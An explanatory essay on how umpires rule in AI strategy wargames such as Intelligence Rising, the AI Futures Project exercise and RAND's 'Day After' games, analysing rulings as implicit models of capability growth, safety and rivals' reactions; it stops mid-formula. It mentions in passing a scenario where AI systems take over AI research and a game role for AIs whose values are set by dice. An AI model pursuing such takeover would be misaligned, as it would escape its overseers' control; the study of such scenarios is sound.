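# How umpires' rulings in AI strategy games work as hidden models of AI races

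## What do umpires decide in an AI strategy game?

In an AI strategy game, people play governments, AI companies and other actors through months or years of simulated AI development, usually in a single afternoon. The players choose what their actors do, and an umpire decides the results, such as whether a research project succeeds, whether a new system is safe, or how a rival government responds. Universities, think tanks and forecasting groups run these games to train decision-makers and to explore how competition over AI might go, and several have published their findings. Those findings depend partly on the umpire's decisions, since each decision works as a small model of how the world reacts to a move.

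Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed Intelligence Rising, a game in which four teams play the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese technology company). The moves in the following turn are imaginary, but its format roughly follows *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for the game's players. After some negotiation, each team submits two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. Alphabet announces cheap AI tutors for American schools and quietly tries to hire Tencent's best researchers. China publicly proposes a safety treaty and secretly orders its hackers to copy Alphabet's newest model. The umpire considers all the moves together. To resolve the theft, the umpire rolls several six-sided dice, on which a 5 or a 6 is a success, and gets a 6. The umpire then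 tells the Chinese team what it has stolen, decides whether Alphabet has noticed, and describes the new state of the world to all the teams.

Rolling the dice was a small part of that. The umpire first had to accept that such a theft was possible and decide how many dice to give it, for which the slides give no rule. When the roll succeeded, the umpire had to decide whether the hackers got the whole model or only some of its code. The umpire also chose how much Washington learned about the theft, and the American team will treat that as fact when it plans its next move. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, a study by people who run the game, write that each team has numerical scores for its powers and budget, which help to resolve such actions. They say the game still needs "significant on-the-spot judgement" from the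 facilitator.

### How umpires rule

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and then face the consequences. The conflict need not be military. A tabletop exercise is a wargame small enough to play around a table in a few hours. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place it between the decision game and the full-scale wargame. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, often without needing anyone to make rulings. A full-scale wargame lasts for days and can take a year or more to prepare. Most AI strategy games are tabletop exercises, and one person can often run the whole game.

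In wargaming, adjudication means deciding what the players' moves achieve and how the game world changes. A ruling is one such decision, about a single move or event. The umpire is whoever adjudicates, whether a person, a team or an AI, and may also be called the facilitator, game master, control team or white cell.

The umpire's job goes back to the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel ("war game") of the 1820s. Its inventors, the von Reisswitz family, drew up tables of results, such as the casualties from musket fire at a given range over a given time (Turnitsa, 2016, *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*). By the 1870s some officers found the tables too slow and wanted an experienced umpire to rule from judgement instead.

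Game designers still face that choice. In rigid adjudication, rules in a printed table or a computer program determine the outcome, and nobody may overrule them. This is fast and can even work without an umpire, but the rules cover only the moves that the designer foresaw. In free adjudication, the umpire considers the moves and describes what happens. This method can handle any move, but Turnitsa notes that it is slow and leaves room for the umpire's opinions and biases. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire uses a formal system and may adjust its results. This can be the slowest method, because the staff have to enter data into the system as well as exercise judgement.

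Umpires in AI strategy games tend to rely more on judgement than on fixed rules, partly because players invent moves that no designer has foreseen, such as a new international agency or a secret merger. Designers also have much less data to put in tables. A Prussian officer could check a musketry table on a firing range, but nobody has comparable records of what happens when two governments race to build a machine more capable than any person.

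Umpires also decide how to handle chance. A deterministic ruling uses the expected or most likely result. In Turnitsa's example, a naval gun fires 100 rounds, each with a 0.25 chance of hitting, and the umpire records 25 hits. A stochastic ruling uses dice or another random element. Over a long battle, the two methods give similar results for gunfire, but they can differ for a single decisive event. If a newly deployed AI system has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected result is a quarter of a catastrophe, which is not a possible outcome, and an umpire who always chooses the most likely result will never rule that the catastrophe happens.

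Games also differ in whether the players take part in the ruling. In open adjudication, players describe and defend their moves and discuss the outcome as a group. In the matrix game, invented by the designer Chris Engle, a player first argues that a move should succeed, then the opponents argue that it should not, the umpire sets a probability based on both arguments, and a dice roll decides the outcome. In closed adjudication, the umpires confer privately and announce the result. Secret moves more or less force a game into closed adjudication, because the group cannot discuss a break-in, for example, without revealing it to the target.

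When several experts umpire together, they can each write down a probability without conferring, then take the median and roll dice against it. Suppose five panel members put a treaty's chances at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90%. The median is 30%, while the average is 38% because the one optimist pulls it up. The panel also leaves a written record of its probabilities, which a lone umpire seldom does, and this shows how far the experts disagreed. Researchers have compared adjudication methods by experiment, but most AI strategy games use methods that developed through practice.

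### Intelligence Rising

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about the future of AI. The game "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, but Avin and others kept developing it. For about two years it had almost no rules. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) report more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. In the early format, players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, over four to eight turns of one or two years each. The results depended heavily on what the paper calls the facilitator's "world model".

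One of those games shows how much the facilitator supplied. Three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The facilitator's final summary, for 2035, put unemployment at 17.1%, with most people content thanks to a universal basic income. China was preparing a small city on Mars. Sources had confirmed that somebody had built AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system roughly as capable as people across the board), and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. The players' moves may well have led to the basic income or the Mars programme, but the facilitator probably supplied the exact unemployment rate.

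In September 2019 a design workshop in Oxford produced the first structured version, with fixed teams, numerical resources and a technology tree (a preset map of which AI advances must come before others). An online version followed in 2020, with explicit conditions for winning and losing. CSER says that fixing the roles, resources and research options made the games more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needs. This moved some of the judgement from the facilitator to the people who had written the rules, although for several years these were largely the same people.

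The main published evidence on the game covers the period after that change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 participants, in teams of two or three. Three facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games, sharing some, and all three had helped design the game and co-wrote the study. At least 39 of the games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The study therefore records what three closely connected umpires saw while playing with fairly well-informed groups, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

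A session takes about four hours. Each round represents two years, and a game often spans ten to fourteen years. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has maintained the game since 2022. It now has five versions for different audiences, two of which are still free-form. The teams have also changed with the industry. By March 2025, the company teams might be OpenAI or DeepSeek, Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

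The rules are only partly public. The players' slides, which anyone can read, give the number of actions, the dice threshold, a few sample technology cards and the conditions for winning and losing. The two papers describe the turn structure and the resources. No full rulebook or facilitators' guide appears to be available, even after the new publications of 2025 and 2026. *AGI Development Role Playing Game*, a public write-up by someone who had played Intelligence Rising, describes a home-made variant for 8 to 20 players that adds the AI alignment community as a separate group. In this variant, the game makers write each group's goals, resources and weaknesses, so the starting world differs somewhat from host to host.

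### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. The group says on its *About Us* page that it has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times, with congressional staff, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies among the players. The exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. In the version on that page, play begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy.

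A newer version starts in January 2028, with an AI that can work like a remote employee. The listing for one session, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, gives the roles as the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents one to three months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising. The umpire, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is "genuinely uncertain". The dice rule gives the umpire a good deal of power, because the umpire has to judge which outcomes are uncertain enough for a roll and may never roll for a move that seems hopeless.

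*AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, and players now begin from a point in its scenario. A new session that resembles the scenario therefore supports it less than it would if the two had separate origins.

Very little of the rulebook is public, and people who want to host the exercise fill in a form. Hosts evidently receive enough to run it, since Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a session that the group ran exactly "as is" before adapting the exercise to questions about animals. In response to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a reader complained that the team had published "precious little mechanical information". Another reader asked for the rules in the comments on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's essay. In the same comments, someone who had played for more than six hours wished for faithful responses to creative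 strategies, and felt that the game master had time only for "quick ad-hoc calls". This is one player's impression, though it fits the free style of umpiring that the Montréal listing describes.

The essay itself is about an even looser game, D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame, in which about 40 people played three rounds. The game had no resource system. A team could declare that it was releasing a new model or attacking another country's networks, and the game master's discretion was the only limit. Players found it hard to guess what the game master would allow.

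### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, according to its page on the *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the Infinite Potential series, players act as members of a committee of the National Security Council, the body that advises the US president on security. They discuss a crisis in a meeting chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend a response.

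*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, the players learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. A companion report with the same main title (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. RAND has also used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members.

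Umpires have much less to decide during play in a scripted game. The summary of Two Moonshots doesn't mention anyone ruling on whether the committee's first recommendation worked, and the news in the second turn is part of the scenario. The game still contains assumptions about AI progress, but the designers made them beforehand, when they decided that an American company would claim AGI in that turn. The public record consists mainly of after-action reports, which describe the scenario and what the players said about it. These reports cover a fair share of what matters in a scripted game, because the script contains most of the rulings.

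### Language models as umpires

Some designers have given the umpire's job to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, built the best documented of these systems, Snow Globe. It lets people, AI or a mixture of both handle every stage of a game, from preparing the scenario to analysing the results, according to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024). One of the paper's case studies is a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. In April 2025, In-Q-Tel and the CIA used Snow Globe for a game in which six people played alongside AI assistants. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues argue in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) that language models' tendency to make things up, a fault in most uses, is useful in an umpire, who has to produce unplanned outcomes that still make sense in the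 game.

Snow Globe's source code is public, but the program works with whichever language model its user chooses, and readers cannot learn from the code how that model will rule on a treaty or a theft.

Smaller projects divide the work in other ways. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes grim, a chatbot that uses one language model to list the possible outcomes of a move and give each a weight. The program draws one outcome at random, and another model works it into the story. The odds are therefore written down before the outcome is drawn, much as they are with a panel of experts. Players can also make some of the rulings themselves by telling grim to assume that certain facts are true. In *AGI Multi Agent Alignment Simulation*, an open-source project, language models play the companies that made them, and a three-tier jury judges their behaviour and updates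 the world each turn.

Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, has published rules for its game set in the world of *AI 2027*. Five teams play six rounds, and an AI game master processes their moves together. According to the rules, the game involves no dice and no luck. That may be too strong, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and the same five strategies could lead to a different outcome if the game were played again. The Long Game Project produces tools for tabletop exercises and advises institutions that want to run them.

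### The rulings that matter most

Umpires in these games rule on elections, lawsuits, military strikes and much else, but three subjects come up repeatedly and have the most influence on how a game ends. The first is capability growth, or how far and how fast AI advances given what the players put into research. The second is safety success, or whether the safety work behind an advanced system was good enough when somebody deploys it. The third is rivals' reactions, or how other governments, companies and publics respond to a move, including all those that no player controls.

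In Intelligence Rising, the first two are part of the conditions for winning. A team can win by building up a large lead in one of its powers or its budget, or by safely developing a transformative technology. Everybody loses if any team develops such a technology without sufficient safety measures, or if global stability falls to zero. A ruling on whether one system is safe can therefore determine whether one team wins or everybody loses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give two examples of questions that their facilitators resolved in different ways: how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be, and what happens when a state nationalises a company.

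## In what sense is an umpire's ruling a formal model?

### The transition rule

At the end of each turn, an umpire takes the game world as it stands, looks at what the teams have done, and decides what the world looks like next. As a formula:

next state = F(state, moves, chance; parameters)

F is the transition rule. The state is everything in the game world that can affect what happens later. In Intelligence Rising, part of it is on paper: each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, its AI researchers, and the technologies it has unlocked. The umpire keeps the rest in their head, including things like whether Washington suspects that China has stolen a model. The moves are what the teams submitted that turn. Chance is the dice or any other random element. The parameters are the numbers built into the rule, such as the 5 or 6 a die must show for a success.

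A ruling is the value of F for one state and one set of moves. The umpire also applies a second function, which determines how much of the new state each team learns. Two games with the same F can develop differently if one umpire reveals a secret laboratory and the other does not.

A rigid rulebook states F explicitly. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes the simplest kind, a combat table without dice. The umpire divides the attacker's points by the defender's and looks up the result for that ratio, which is always the same. Anyone can work out the results in advance and dispute the table.

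Even a written F can contain assumptions that its users don't know about. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how wargames fail, includes an essay by Rubel, who worked at the US Naval War College. He recalls a student game there that used a RAND computer model to decide the results of air operations. The players commanding the American air forces kept complaining about their results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave American aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. Somebody had entered that parameter before aircraft carried infrared imaging and pilots wore night-vision goggles, and nobody had looked at it since.

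A free umpire keeps F in their head and reveals it only through individual rulings. Observers see the world before the move, the move, and the world afterwards. If the umpire rules that two governments sign a treaty, observers can't tell whether the umpire gave that outcome a 30% or a 90% chance. Avin and colleagues report that in the early, unstructured version of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator sometimes used a random number generator and tried to keep the underlying world model sound by following AI research.

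The formula also helps to identify what people don't know. Rubel borrows a scale of "indeterminacy" from the wargaming scholar John Hanley. Under stochastic indeterminacy, people know the process but not how the dice will fall. Under strategic indeterminacy, they also don't know what their opponents will choose. Under structural indeterminacy, they understand the problem too poorly to describe it in either of those ways, so they can't write down F. Hanley thinks that wargames suit structurally indeterminate problems. A race to build AGI is surely one, so the umpire has to supply a rule for a process that nobody knows how to describe.

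### From move to die roll

An American team might announce that it is nationalising Alphabet's AI division. Intelligence Rising's facilitators have differed on this kind of move. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The umpire starts with two dice, on the view that a president can put a lot of pressure on a company but seldom takes one over. An AI accident frightened voters last turn, which adds a die. The American team has more soft power than Alphabet, which adds another. Alphabet spent one of its actions lobbying Congress, which removes one. That leaves three dice, and the umpire says that a single 5 or 6 will be enough. Written out, the reasoning is:

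dice = 2 + accident + influence − lobbying

chance of success = 1 − (2/3)^dice

Accident, influence and lobbying each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Each die fails two times in three, so the probability that all three fail is 8/27, and the takeover succeeds with probability 19/27, or about 70%. The umpire rolls 2, 3 and 5, then announces that the government now controls the laboratory, a fifth of the laboratory's researchers have resigned, and China has put its forces on alert.

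All this might take a minute, and the umpire would probably never write down either formula. The ruling still assumed a good deal:

- Three variables affected the odds. The courts did not, although the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. Nor did the next election, or the cost of compensating shareholders.
- The accident was worth one die, however popular or unpopular the president was. The dice also brought in a curve of their own. Going from one die to two raises the chance of success by 22 percentage points, and going from three to four raises it by only 10. An umpire who thinks in dice accepts that curve, perhaps without noticing.
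- The starting number was two. With one die fewer in total, the chance would have been 56%, and with one more, 80%.
- The takeover could only succeed or fail. In Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, true nationalisation comes more easily in China, and public-private partnerships come more easily in the United States. A yes-or-no roll leaves out what may be the likeliest American result.
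- The resignations and the Chinese alert followed without any roll, as if they were certain.

The last of these may matter most. Two umpires who agree on the 70% can still send the game in different directions, because one thinks the researchers would resign and the other thinks they would stay.

### Why the umpire ruled that way

The umpire may have chosen three dice because of a belief about American politics. The reason may instead have been that only forty minutes remained, and a failed takeover would have left the American team with nothing to do. Or the players may have been civil servants, and the organisers wanted them to practise running a nationalised laboratory. Any of these motives could lead to the same three dice and 70%. A ruling is evidence about the world only if it comes from a belief about the world, and it is only as reliable as that belief.

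According to Rubel, the sponsor's objectives, the time available and sometimes the conflicting interests of stakeholders govern the results of moves in free games. The control team may decide that a certain situation has to exist by a certain point, then work backward to a plausible account of how it came about. Rubel finds this most often in educational games, but also in research games. The desired outcome is then one of the inputs to F. If the umpire would reach that outcome whatever the players did, F no longer depends on their moves.

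The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 shows how something done to make a game work can turn into a finding. The organisers wanted to study fast decisions by military commanders on the brink of war, so the game's directors pressed the small group of experts playing the national leadership to decide quickly and aggressively. This let the commanders strike first, and they won a smashing victory. The official report praised the speed of command that computer networks made possible. Rubel, who observed the game, thinks the leadership's behaviour was too unrealistic to support any such conclusion.

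Intelligence Rising is mainly for teaching, and one of its stated aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. This doesn't mean that its facilitators bend the odds to make a point, but they acknowledge the possibility. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list facilitators "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions" among the study's limitations, since the same people designed and run the game.

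It should be possible to separate the motives, at least roughly. An organiser could give an umpire the same position and move twice, once with an hour left to play and once with five minutes, or once for students and once for ministers. If the umpire's odds rest on beliefs about the world, they shouldn't change. Organisers can also reduce pressure from sponsors. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of professional wargamers, advises against letting sponsors adjudicate. It also recommends that the sponsor approve the written rules of adjudication, which seems to restore some of the same influence.

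### The umpire as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that umpires are dominant players in a game, though designers assume they are impartial controllers. He gives this assumption as one of two main reasons that common methods of adjudication break down on novel problems. The other is that designers treat the players' decisions as the game's main output. He had set out the reasoning in a 2011 conference talk, also called *Adjudication*.

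The talk starts with small-scale combat, where adjudication works fairly well. Umpires know from physics and a long record of past engagements what could happen, so they only have to pick one of the possible outcomes, by dice or by choice. Downes-Martin asks how many information wars have happened during regional nuclear conflicts, and suggests zero is a reasonable answer. In a game about such a war, the umpires must first decide what is possible, then what happened, and then what each team finds out. If they want to steer play towards the sponsor's questions, they also have to forecast how the players will react.

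Umpires do all this with about as little knowledge as the players have. They may have better expert advisers, but Downes-Martin asks why, in that case, the game hasn't replaced the players with those experts. He concludes that adjudicators make the rules "dynamically from a position of ignorance". Yet an umpire has more control than a player, who chooses only one input to the transition rule F. The umpire chooses F itself, and can do so after seeing the player's choice.

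Experience may make matters worse. Downes-Martin cites work suggesting that older and more experienced people overestimate their control over events, and experiments in which people in the bottom quarter for ability placed themselves in the second-highest quarter. Game organisers tend to pick senior people as umpires and advisers, and these people may feel sure of themselves on a subject where nobody has any experience.

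Much of this carries over to AI, where umpires have no past races to go by. The argument seems weaker where Downes-Martin calls adjudicators unskilled "by definition" because the problem is novel. Novel problems usually have familiar parts. A lawyer who knows the steel case knows something useful about nationalising an AI company, and an engineer can estimate how long a data centre takes to build. The argument also shows only that umpires are in a position to dominate. How much they dominate in practice depends on how much a game's results change with a different umpire, compared with different players.

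Downes-Martin cites research that people can't reliably say what they would have decided with different information, so players' decisions in an imagined future are a poor guide to what they would decide in a real one. He would rather study beliefs, which tend to survive contrary evidence and so might carry over from the game to real life. In a 2009 nuclear wargame, analysts compared the messages each side meant to send with those the other side received. He proposed examining umpires and their advisers in the same way, as players whose moves need explaining, which the analysts had not done in 2009.

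### The hand wave

In the essay that Weuve and colleagues include, Rubel describes a fault he calls the "hand wave". Umpires let something happen that breaks the laws of physics or the rules of the game because they are judging events too abstractly to notice. In his example, the umpires assumed that a brigade of marines could join up with its stored equipment at sea, though nobody had shown that this could be done. Umpires may also skip the logistics or credit a weapon with more than it can do.

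According to the essay, hand waves are sometimes justified, for instance when a game explores capabilities that don't yet exist, as long as somebody keeps close track of the assumptions. Otherwise the game's report can fill up with garbage, and the senior people who read it probably won't be able to tell. This exception covers a few rulings about future weapons in most wargames, but it covers nearly every ruling that matters in an AI strategy game, because the game is about systems that nobody has built.

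Suppose that, after the takeover, the umpire lets the American team move Alphabet's researchers and computers to a secure government site within the same turn. Nobody asks whether the site has enough electricity. The next turn, the team trains the world's strongest model there. In the discussion afterwards, several players conclude that nationalisation secures a lead, but their conclusion assumes the site had enough electricity.

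Analysts can't always recover the assumption by asking the umpire, either. Umpires who rule by "professional judgment" may not know exactly why they ruled as they did, as Rubel points out in the essay. For Intelligence Rising, facilitators completed a documentation form for 17 of the 43 games in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study. They recorded the date and place, the players, any changes to the format and the main events, and ranked how strongly eleven themes had featured. The study doesn't list odds or reasons for rulings among the form's contents. Such a form records what happened in a game but very little of F, which is why Rubel wants umpires to keep track of their major assumptions as they go.

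Skipping time has a similar effect. Professional games have to finish on schedule, so directors often jump ahead to the next phase, and the umpires have to assume all the decisions the players would have made in between. The game then becomes, in the essay's words, "a sort of story told by the umpires". In Intelligence Rising, each team takes only two actions for every two simulated years, so the umpire has to decide a lot of what happens in that time.

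### Do games need to be models?

Some wargamers would say that focusing on F misses the point of playing. In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that games are powerful because they change the people who play them. Players live through a story and bear the consequences of their decisions, which prepares them for real crises through something "less tangible than facts or models". One of their examples is a novel about biological terrorism, *The Cobra Event*, which affected President Clinton more than his official briefings had. The White House ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998, and Clinton later asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* also argues that the advantage of games lies in the human element, and warns that elaborate models can get in the way.

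Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can"*, turn this into a theory of what games can teach. They regard a wargame as an immersive thought experiment whose insights are valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect how they understand the situation. Whether those decisions succeed matters much less. On this view, a bad ruling on nationalisation would do limited harm, because the purpose is to study why the American team wanted the company.

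If a team takes over a laboratory and then finds that nobody in the government has the authority to shut it down, the team has learned something regardless of the dice rolls. Rubel similarly says that free games can expose flaws in a plan or connections that people had missed, but can't show "who would win".

But the players' reasoning depends partly on the rulings. On the first turn, a team reasons from its briefing and its own knowledge. By the fourth, it is reasoning about a world that the umpire has largely built, and it has learned what this umpire tends to allow. Ellison and Shepherd themselves insist that designers fix the rules in advance and explain them to the players. Without such rules, they write, a game's outcomes depend on chance or on the "whim" of the facilitators and adjudicators, and players lose the means and the motive to decide well. Vivid experience can also mislead.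 Perla and McGrady accept that games change people "for good or ill", and Clinton, after reading the novel, asked intelligence experts to assess how credible it was.

### Does a free umpire have a rule at all?

Another objection is that rulings matter but have no F behind them. Pace, in *Seminar Gaming*, recommends games that rely on human judgement for problems "too complex for algorithmic solution". If no algorithm can do the umpire's job, analysts may be inventing a formula for it afterwards. The umpire who gave the takeover three dice on Monday might give it one on Tuesday for no reason.

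An umpire's rulings are a formal model in a useful sense if a fairly short rule, using only variables from the game, would predict them better than guesswork. This could vary between umpires. Some function F will always fit the past rulings if the state includes details such as the umpire's mood, the time of day and the last thing anybody said, but it will be no use for predicting the next one.

One reply is to let F produce a probability distribution instead of a single result. An inconsistent umpire then still has a transition rule, though a noisy one, and researchers can measure the noise by presenting the same move again. Suppose an umpire gives the takeover a 50% chance on one occasion, 70% on another and 90% on a third. Somebody who sees only the outcomes will see the takeover succeed about 70% of the time, the average of the three, just as it would under an umpire who said 70% every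 time.

The variance, a standard measure of spread, is also 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both umpires. For the inconsistent umpire, 0.183 of this (the average of 0.5 × 0.5, 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.9 × 0.1) comes from the dice. The other 0.027, or about 13% of the total, comes from the changing odds. With one roll per ruling, researchers can't work out this split from the outcomes alone, however many they collect, so they have to ask the umpires for their odds.

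So the reply works if somebody records the odds and the rule stays the same long enough to be measured. But according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Intelligence Rising facilitators shared lessons after their games and made small changes to the rules and materials, so a ruling from 2020 and one from 2024 may come from different versions of F. Unfamiliar moves are also a problem, because a record of how an umpire ruled on ten takeovers is little help in predicting a ruling on a merger between two governments' AI programmes. Handling moves that nobody foresaw is the main reason to have a free umpire.

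The odds that umpires announce may not be the ones they apply. When the Japanese navy gamed its attack on Midway in 1942, a dice roll resulted in the loss of one of its aircraft carriers, and the umpires restored it. Historians have often treated this as a sign of overconfidence. Rubel defends the umpires because the roll had produced a very improbable hit by high-level bombers, which had generally proved ineffective against ships. Either way, the game's transition rule included the umpires' veto over the dice, so an analyst working from the printed odds would have got the rule wrong.

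Even a perfectly measured distribution describes the umpire and may have little to do with the world. Rubel accepts dice for things like radar detection, which are a matter of chance, but objects to using them in place of parts of reality that the designers have left out. In one student game, a small fleet beat a larger one by rolling a 1 or a 2 on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The odds of that are about 3 in 10,000, and he thinks the real factors behind such an upset would line up far less often. The 30% chance that the takeover fails has the same weakness. Nobody worked out how often courts, elections and angry shareholders stop a takeover, though the figure appears to allow for them. An umpire could put the chance of success at 70% on a hundred occasions even if the true figure were 10%.

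## How do the games decide how fast AI capabilities grow?

Designers leave less to the umpire's judgement on AI progress than on most other subjects. Research goes on every turn, so they can write a rule for it in advance, whereas players may propose a treaty that nobody foresaw. Intelligence Rising uses a technology tree and dice, while the AI Futures Project's exercise follows a timetable from a forecast. Each rule implies a claim about how soon AI will surpass people.

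### Research dice

In the 2020 version of Intelligence Rising that Avin and colleagues describe, each box in the tree is a technology that unlocks later technologies, products and capabilities. On the sample cards in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, early language technology unlocks a text-completion product, which adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda, which adds a point of soft power.

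The game counts AI researchers in units of "talent". Every turn, a team divides its talent between research on new technologies and development of products, in public or in secret. Each unit is worth one die. If a single success is enough, and each of n dice succeeds with probability q, the chance of getting the technology that turn is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

In the slides, a 5 or a 6 counts as a success when the umpire resolves actions, which makes q one third. The slides don't include the threshold for research dice or the number of successes a technology needs, so the figures below are illustrative. If a 5 or a 6 counts, the chance of at least one success is 70% with three dice and 91% with six. If only a 6 counts, it is 42% with three dice and 67% with six. In both cases, a team that doubles its researchers gets much less than double the chance.

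That changes if a technology needs two successes. If a 5 or a 6 counts as a success, three dice give a 26% chance of getting the technology and six give 65%, so doubling the researchers multiplies the chance by two and a half. Suppose the American and Chinese teams have three dice each and are thinking of merging their programmes. If one success is enough, the chance that at least one of them gets the technology this turn is 91%, whether they merge or not. If two are needed, the chance is 45% if they stay separate and 65% if they merge. Merging would therefore speed up AI when the rules require two successes but not when they require one. Players who concluded from the game that joint research speeds up AI would be relying on the number of successes the rules require.

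The dice also imply a date for the most advanced AI. In the later version of the game, the tree has two lanes of levels, with radically transformative AI (RTAI) at level four. Suppose a team starts below level one, tries for one level in each two-year turn with three dice, and needs one success each time:

| A research die succeeds on | Chance of a level per turn | RTAI within 10 years | RTAI within 14 years |
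|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 70% | 54% | 88% |
| 6 only | 42% | 10% | 33% |

Moving the threshold by one face of the die reduces the chance of RTAI within ten years from slightly over half to one in ten. All these figures would be higher if several teams raced at once or if teams hired. Even a designer who picks a threshold to make the game more enjoyable is choosing how soon RTAI is likely to arrive.

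### What a technology tree leaves out

A team can't skip a level. The tree has no box for an unexpected method that leads straight from level two to level four, so the umpire would have to overrule the tree to allow it. Some players try to get around the system. Avin and colleagues found that they proposed products that weren't on the cards or set up new organisations. The umpire then has to rule on research using their own judgement.

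Every box in the tree also stands for a technology that is possible and will work once somebody rolls well enough. A team with three dice and a one-third chance on each would fail five turns in a row only about once in 440 attempts. Researchers fear that real progress could stall because developers run out of data, electricity or money, or because the methods stop improving, but in the game this happens only if the umpire introduces it. The assumption predates the tree, as CSER writes that the early free-form version typically continued until RTAI emerged.

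Players can stop the research themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before AGI, or before "comprehensive AI services" (a large set of specialised systems that together could match AGI), frequently led to better outcomes, though they think such caution may be less realistic. In the first games with a technology tree, players nearly always kept pursuing more advanced technologies with all the resources they had, even after earlier ones had proved destabilising. Progress in this game therefore stops only through a political decision. A group that wants to study how governments would behave if AI fell short of their expectations would need a different tree.

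Players' choice of research also affects how fast capabilities grow. Avin and colleagues noticed that the number of options overwhelmed some players, who picked at random, settled quickly for something good enough, or aimed at one distant technology. They attributed this partly to the game's mechanics, but thought it might also reflect a real difficulty. With the same talent and dice rolls, a team that picks at random will advance more slowly than one that studies the technology tree.

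### Following a forecast

The AI Futures Project's exercise uses a forecast, rather than dice rolls, to set the pace of AI progress. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI in one session, writes that AI abilities accelerated at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, with the AI character becoming more capable every round. He rolled dice at the start to determine the AI's values.

In the transition rule F, the level of AI in this exercise depends by default only on the date. The teams' moves determine who controls the AI and what they do with it. Fixing the schedule saves the umpire time, ensures that every group meets the same sequence of systems, and prevents unlucky dice rolls from keeping officials on chatbots for all four hours.

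Players can still change the pace with a large enough move. In one variant, a capable and worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI. In another, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. The timetable is a default that the umpire can adjust, but the project hasn't published the rule the umpire needs to do so. If half the world's AI chips are gone, progress might slow by half, or by much less because the laboratories drop their least useful experiments first.

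The timetable also limits what the teams can do. The session with the missile strikes began about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the Chinese team had little time to persuade anyone to support a treaty. If the scenario had started two years earlier with the same players, China might have looked less helpless.

### When AI speeds up AI research

In the forecast behind the timetable, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI researchers, who speed it up further. *AI 2027* expresses this speedup as a "progress multiplier", the speed of AI research with AI's help divided by its speed without it. The multiplier is 1.5 for an early system called Agent-1, 3 for Agent-2, and 4 once 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are at work.

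A very simple model shows the mechanism. Let L be the level of AI, counted in units of the progress that researchers could make in one year without AI's help. Then:

progress per year = 1 + aL

The parameter a is the amount that each unit of progress adds to the speed of research. If a is zero, AI gains 1 unit a year, or 4 units in four years. If a is 0.5 and the speed changes once a year, AI gains 1 unit in the first year, 1.5 in the second, 2.25 in the third and about 3.4 in the fourth, or 8.1 in total.

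Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. To include this, divide by a second term:

progress per year = (1 + aL) / (1 + bL)

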